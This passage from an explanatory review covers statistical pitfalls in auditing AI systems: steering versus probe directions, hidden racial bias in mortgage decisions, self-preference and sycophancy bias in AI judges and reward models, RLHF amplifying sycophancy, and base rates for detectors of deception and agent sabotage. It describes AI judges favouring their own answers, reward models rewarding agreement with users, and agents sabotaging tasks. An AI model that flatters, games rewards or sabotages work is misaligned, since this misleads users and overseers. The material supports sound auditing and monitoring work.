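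Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance of an activation within the groups, with an AUC of 96% to 98%, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was roughly 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction closer to the mean difference.

The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. "Near the best probe" means λ equals the average variance. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

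| | Near the best probe | Near the best probe, matched texts | Best direction | Best direction, matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

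In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

With matched texts, Gemma's truthfulness result reversed, and even the direction near the best probe steered better than the mean difference. This was mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 once the prompt no longer included an instruction to answer carefully.

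The location of the best steering direction is therefore unstable, but it almost always lies further towards the mean difference than the best probe does. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each of the three models for both concepts, and found this order in 59 of the 60 combinations, although the ranges of best steering directions and best probes overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Neighbouring layers of the same model are not independent tests, so this result is weaker evidence than 59 out of 60 independent tests would be.

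Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The best probes have a cosine similarity to the mean difference of only 0.25 to 0.46. With the side effect held fixed, a push along them could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is not enough to make up for the poor alignment. A simple calculation based on this assumption predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept in the main experiment, although it underestimated some of the effects.

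The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a trivia question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" and counted how often they switched to "I don't know" on questions where their wrong answers had been inconsistent. Steering with the mean difference increased these switches by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction increased them by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect by only 7, 9 and 1.

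### When the choice hardly matters

For some traits, a trained probe and the mean difference give almost the same direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared the weights of a logistic regression with the difference of means in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For compassion, the average cosine similarity across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen.

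Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest answers in Qwen's activations, which meant the logistic regression direction had to differ more from the mean difference to separate them. Their data collection probably made the two directions more similar. They told the model to behave in opposite ways, which creates a large contrast, and averaged the activations over each answer, which removes some of the noise that a filter would otherwise cancel.

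Herbster and colleagues' probe directions also steered the model well. With a system prompt that told Llama to be dishonest, its average honesty score was 24 out of 100. Steering raised it to between 62 and 77, depending on the method, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. This is good evidence that a probe's direction can affect behaviour, but not that it steers better than the mean difference, because they didn't compare the two.

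### Does good separation predict a strong effect?

If some readable directions have no effect, it would help to know in advance which ones do. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours, using the mean difference between positive and negative examples as the steering direction. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along that direction. Separation along discriminant and logistic regression directions also predicted steering success.

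This doesn't contradict the birth-year result, because Braun compared different behaviours, while Emneby and colleagues compared different directions for one property. A behaviour that separates well may be easier to steer even though some directions that separate it are useless for steering.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a similar link in capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the differences between activations recorded just before it gave in and just before it held firm on the same question. They tested how well this direction separated the two outcomes on questions not used to compute it, then removed it from every layer of three models.

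| Model | AUC of the direction | Change in switches to a wrong answer, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2% | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction reduced the switch rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the direction had no clear effect, even though it separated the outcomes better than shuffled labels would. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a direction predicts whether it affects behaviour, but its statistical significance does not.

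Three models are little evidence for that rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the direction in that model could matter as much as the one in the larger model. The Llama result is more certain because its interval rules out an effect of that size, although Llama produced repetitive text in 13% of the test conversations, with or without the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil planned to run the same test on a 14-billion-parameter model with an AUC of 72.0%, but postponed it to limit costs.

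### Names on mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used steering to look for racial bias that a model's decisions don't reveal. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Gemma-3-12B had to approve or deny each application.

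The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, of which it approved the White-named application in 12 and the Black-named one in 10. Its confidence in its decisions didn't differ significantly either.

The names still affected the activations. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activations for White-named applications from those for Black-named ones to get the pattern for race. The pattern's length grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

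They interpret the growth as the model amplifying information about race. However, the vector was only about 1% as large as the activations both in layer 24 and near the end of the network, so it seems to have grown mostly in step with the activations between those layers.

To test whether this difference could influence decisions, they multiplied the vector by up to 40 and added it to the activations of 32 approved White-named applications. In layers 18 to 24, a factor of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Far fewer decisions changed when they shifted the activations of denied Black-named applications the opposite way, towards the White average. They describe this as a hidden bias that works in one direction.

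A simple linear effect would produce some of the contrast, so that part needs no such explanation. Tripathy and Buckmann expected a model that treats race symmetrically to deny approved applications about equally often, whether they pushed White-named ones towards the Black average or Black-named ones towards the White average. But the first push adds the vector and the second subtracts it. If adding it makes approval less likely, subtracting it should make approval more likely, so approved Black-named applications should stay approved.

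The better test of symmetry is to push denied Black-named applications towards the White average and check whether the model approves them. The model approved few, which may reflect a real asymmetry or may mean that the denied applications were further from the cutoff than the approved ones. Measuring how far each push moved the model's preference for approval could distinguish these explanations, whereas counting changed decisions can't.

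The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering instead affected Black-named applications most, and its effect was strongest in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable changes, and at the layers most sensitive to steering the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers.

### Do large pushes reveal bias in normal use?

A push of 40 times the average difference is far larger than any change that swapping a name would produce. Since the vector is about 1% as large as the activations, multiplying it by 40 makes it about 40% as large. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same Gemma model at a layer in the same sensitive range, and set their limit on side effects using a push of 1%. At 10%, the side effect was about 100 times larger. Their directions and prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that a 40% push disturbs much more than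 the model's information about race.

Emneby and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in only values that the network had produced for real prompts. They cite a warning that unnatural values can activate pathways the network never otherwise uses.

Controls can help show whether the direction of a push matters or only its size. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group and found much weaker steering. But the vectors from those pairs were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same numbers gave smaller pushes. A random vector of the same length as the race vector would be a fairer comparison.

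The matched applications already test the race vector at its natural size, because changing the name shifts the activations by that vector on average. This shift had no detectable effect on approvals. If the effect of steering were proportional to its size, and 40 times the natural size were only just enough to reverse a decision, the natural shift would move the model a fortieth of the way to the cutoff. An effect that small could change the outcome for a few borderline applicants without being detected in 1,500 pairs.

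The steering results show that a strong enough push along this direction can change Gemma's decision. They don't show that Gemma discriminated in these decisions. The effect matters if other conditions could produce a similar one, and Tripathy and Buckmann found in adversarial tests that the model's equal treatment was fragile.

Ablation would test more directly whether the model normally uses the race vector. An auditor could set each application's value along the vector to the average for its pair, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many decisions change. Approval rates are nearly equal, so there would be little overall gap to remove, but the test could show whether the 22 differing decisions depended on the race vector or on some other effect of the names.

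## Reward models, AI judges and detectors of misbehaviour

Reward models and AI judges both grade answers. An AI judge is a language model used to grade or compare models' answers. Grading answers is much like setting salaries. The grade corresponds to the salary, and an independent measure of the answer's quality corresponds to the qualification. The group corresponds to a trait that shouldn't count in itself, such as length, agreement with the user, or having been written by the judge.

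The direct question is whether answers with the trait get higher grades than equally good answers without it. The reverse question is whether answers with the trait are worse than answers without it that got the same grade. Most published audits address only the direct question, but some report enough to answer both.

### One judge, two conclusions

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured whether judges favour their own responses, holding human preference fixed. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models and vote for the better one. For GPT-4 as judge, their results cover 2,238 pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the responses:

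| | GPT-4 chose its own response | GPT-4 chose the other response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People preferred GPT-4's response | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other response | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest among the eight judges tested.

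Reading down the columns gives the reverse comparison. When GPT-4 chose its own response, people agreed 92.0% of the time, and when it chose the other one, they agreed 52.2% of the time. By human standards, the responses GPT-4 chose were therefore better when it had written them, so on this comparison it seems to apply a higher standard to its own responses.

This case has the same structure as the pay dispute. People preferred GPT-4's response in 87.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4 chose its own response in 89.9%, so its responses were well ahead on both measures, by similar amounts.

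A third approach subtracts one of those figures from the other, which gives a self-preference of only 2.3 points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, the judge's score minus a score from independent judges. This measure resembles Thorndike's definition of a fair test, which allows a group the same lead on the score as on merit.

Checkable answers don't remove the difference between the two questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models judge their own answers to maths problems against other models' answers. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Yet among the verdicts in its own favour where exactly one answer was right, 96.6% were correct. Both can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. (Each figure is only half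 of a comparison, since a full reverse comparison also needs the accuracy of its verdicts for the other model.)

### How a fair judge can look biased

Human votes are a noisy measure of quality, and when one group is better on average, noise in the qualification makes the gap from direct regression too large. We can use a hypothetical fair judge to see how large this effect could be in the GPT-4 table.

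Suppose GPT-4 really wrote the better response in 94.4% of the pairs, that it picks the worse response 5.1% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and that people vote for the worse response 7.7% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected counts are 1,851, 109, 160 and 118, almost exactly those in the table. About 163 of the 278 votes for the other response would be mistakes, and GPT-4 would look biased because its choices differed from those mistaken votes.

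This shows that a fairly small error rate among voters could produce the entire 52-point gap. GPT-4 may still have been biased, because other assumptions fit the same four numbers. Wataoka and colleagues also found that several other judges overrated text they found predictable, whoever had written it, but they couldn't test this for GPT-4.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction that infers the judge's true error rates from known human error rates. It assumes that human and judge errors are independent given the true label. If people and judges both overrate long answers, for example, the correction will be wrong.

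Numerical ratings have the same problem. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) ran the direct regression, predicting a judge's score from the human score and whether the judge had written the answer. They used 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three people on the relevant aspects of quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.

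Agreement among the human raters was 0.28 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54. A fair judge whose own answers were truly 0.04 better than the others would then appear to overrate its own answers by 0.46 × 0.04, or about 0.02. The real distortion may be smaller, since this measure of agreement can be low simply because most ratings are high.

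Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. As a check, they replaced the human ratings with average ratings from another family of models and got similar results. But those ratings also contain errors, and *CARE* (2026) shows that averaging judges' ratings gives a biased measure of quality when the same irrelevant factors influence all the judges.

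Another way to correct for noise is to add more of it and extrapolate back to what the coefficients would be with no error. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interviews, did this by adding random errors to its judge-rated variables in line with their estimated reliability. The most important predictor of a good response stayed the same, but some weaker predictors were no longer statistically significant.

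### Changing the judge or the author

An auditor can avoid measuring quality by giving the same answers to different judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, with four model families and 9,312 judgments. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This measure mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004).

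They then compared each family's support from its own judge with its support from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from its own judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges favoured their own families by 7.6 percentage points. The average advantage across all four families was 6.7 points.

Because every judge scores the same answers, errors in measuring their quality can't create this gap. But the design measures favouritism only relative to the other judges, so it would miss a bias that all four shared. It also can't rule out that a judge favours its own family's answers for real merits that the other judges fail to detect. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts in a subset of the data, the coefficient for same-family judging barely changed (from 0.370 to 0.382), although the human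 raters agreed only moderately.

Their data also give a reason to distrust the reverse regression. It needs grades that depend on little besides quality and the trait, but the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

The alternative is to keep the same judge and change which model wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard, not because the answer is its own. They therefore measured how often the judge also chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers 33.5% of its votes and other models' inferior answers 41.1%. The first figure alone would have looked like bias towards its own answers.

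Over 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points in maths, although that estimate is based on only 20 questions. On open-ended tasks, the method uses other models to judge which answers are inferior, so labelling errors could still affect the results.

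In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores Kimi K2.6 gave its own work were 1.09 points higher than those it gave other models' work, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own work 0.90 points lower. After controlling for confounding differences, the paper found no significant self-preference on average.

### Length and agreement with the user

Judges often favour long answers, so many leaderboards report a length-controlled win rate. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual formula, in which the probability that the judge prefers one model's answer is a logistic function of

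model difference + length effect + instruction effect

Setting the length effect to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it answers neither the direct nor the reverse question about length, because it doesn't use an independent measure of quality. If longer answers really are better, the adjustment removes credit they deserve.

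Spiliopoulou and colleagues did ask the direct question, whether AI judges score longer answers higher when human scores are held fixed. Their judges gave longer answers higher scores overall, but the association practically disappeared with this control. Either the longer answers were better or the human raters also favoured length.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used maths problems with known answers instead of human ratings. They measured how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, then lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model then chose the correct answer more often, but several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length.

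In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to open-ended questions, adding one trait at a time, and asked people which version they preferred. AI judges chose the more flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This comparison tests whether the judge favours the trait more than people do, without assuming that the two versions are equally good.

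When an audit tests whether a reward model favours agreement with the user, the reverse answer can depend on who the users are. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could already answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. The reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's answer 95.9% of the time when it was right and 23.7% of the time when it was wrong. A correct answer therefore won 95.9% of the time if it agreed with the user and at most 76.3% if it didn't, so the direct comparison shows an advantage for agreement of about 20 percentage points.

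The reverse comparison also needs the share of users who are right, which the experiment doesn't provide. The following figures use two invented shares, and assume that the model picks the correct answer whenever it rejects a wrong suggestion:

| Users who are right | Winning answers that agree with the user: share correct | Winning answers that disagree: share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
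| 90% | 97% | 67% |

If half the users are right, both comparisons suggest that the model overrates agreement. If 90% are right, winning answers that agree are more likely to be correct than those that disagree, so the reverse comparison suggests that the model underrates agreement. The reverse comparison changes direction when about 68% of users are right, although the reward model behaves the same way throughout.

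### Training on grades and choosing by them

The direct question matters more when a developer trains a model on the grades, because training changes the answers. If the grader gives higher grades to answers with a trait than to equally good answers without it, the model can raise its grades by adding the trait without improving anything else.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Their idealized version of training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user holds a false belief, 20% of a model's answers endorse it, and those answers get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0. With β = 1, training raises their share to about 40%.

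Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect. With four answers, the one kept endorses the false belief unless all four are corrections, so the share of endorsements rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training, a trait becomes more common if answers with it get a higher average reward than other answers to the same prompts. That lead can include both a premium for the trait itself and a reward for real quality that comes with it. The direct coefficient separates the two. (Under strong training the averages aren't enough, because a few answers with very high rewards can make a trait more common even if its average reward is lower.)

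The reverse question matters more when someone must choose between finished answers and can see both the grade and the trait. In an invented example, long answers are one point better than short ones on average. The grade equals quality plus noise, and within each group the noise has the same variance as quality. The grader gives no extra credit for length, but a long answer is still half a point better on average than a short answer with the same grade, so the person should choose the long one.

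Adding half a point to the grade of every long answer would therefore improve this person's choices. But if a developer trained a model on the adjusted grades, the model could gain the half point by padding its answers. The reverse gap would vanish if the grader overrated long answers by a full point. The grades would then be equally informative for long and short answers, but would give a model a strong incentive to pad.

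Removing the excess reward for one trait may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that training can then push a model towards other traits that the reward model overvalues.

### What an alarm means

Evaluating a detector of deception or sabotage requires the same choice. Researchers usually condition on the truth by comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest cases that a detector flags. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, compares methods of catching AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B-A17B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate AI monitor did.

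Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, which means conditioning on the detector's output. This probability also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are deceptive. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of all interactions are attacks, there are 99,000 harmless interactions, so the defence raises 990 false alarms and only 47.6% of its interventions are justified.

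Suppose a company runs a detector on 100,000 answers about each of two topics. On both topics it catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, but deception is ten times as common on the first topic:

| | Topic A | Topic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive answers | 5,000 | 500 |
| Deceptive answers flagged | 4,500 | 450 |
| Honest answers flagged | 950 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 83% | 31% |

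The detector treats an answer the same way on both topics, whether the answer is honest or deceptive. But if the company blocks every flagged answer, most of the answers it blocks on topic B will be honest. The same would be true of two groups of users with different rates of misconduct.

The company could make alarms equally reliable on both topics by raising the threshold for topic B. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for honest and deceptive answers, its false-alarm rate on topic B would have to fall to about 0.07%, and it would catch only 66% of the deception instead of 90%. The detector would then flag a smaller share of both honest and deceptive answers on topic B than on topic A.

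It is often better to keep the threshold the same and change the response. The company could block flagged answers on topic A and send those on topic B to a reviewer. This accounts for the different meanings of the alarms without missing more deception, but it takes up reviewers' time.

An audit also needs to check whether false-alarm rates are equal on each topic. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that deception probes perform very differently on different types of deception, and adjusted the probes' scores using a set of ordinary instructions. A threshold that flags 1% of those instructions might still flag a much larger share of honest answers on a topic such as fraud prevention.

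Errors in the labels can also make a detector seem to perform differently across topics when it doesn't. Suppose reviewers recognize all real deception but wrongly label 1% of honest answers as deceptive, regardless of whether the detector flagged them. On topic B they would label 1,495 answers as deceptive, 995 of them honest. The detector would seem to catch 76% of deception on topic A and only 31% on topic B, although it actually catches 90% on both.

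The measured reliability of its alarms would hardly change, at 83% and 32%. As in the pay models, errors do more harm when they are in the variable the auditor holds fixed. An auditor who finds that a detector misses more deception on one topic should therefore recheck a sample of the missed cases before changing the detector.
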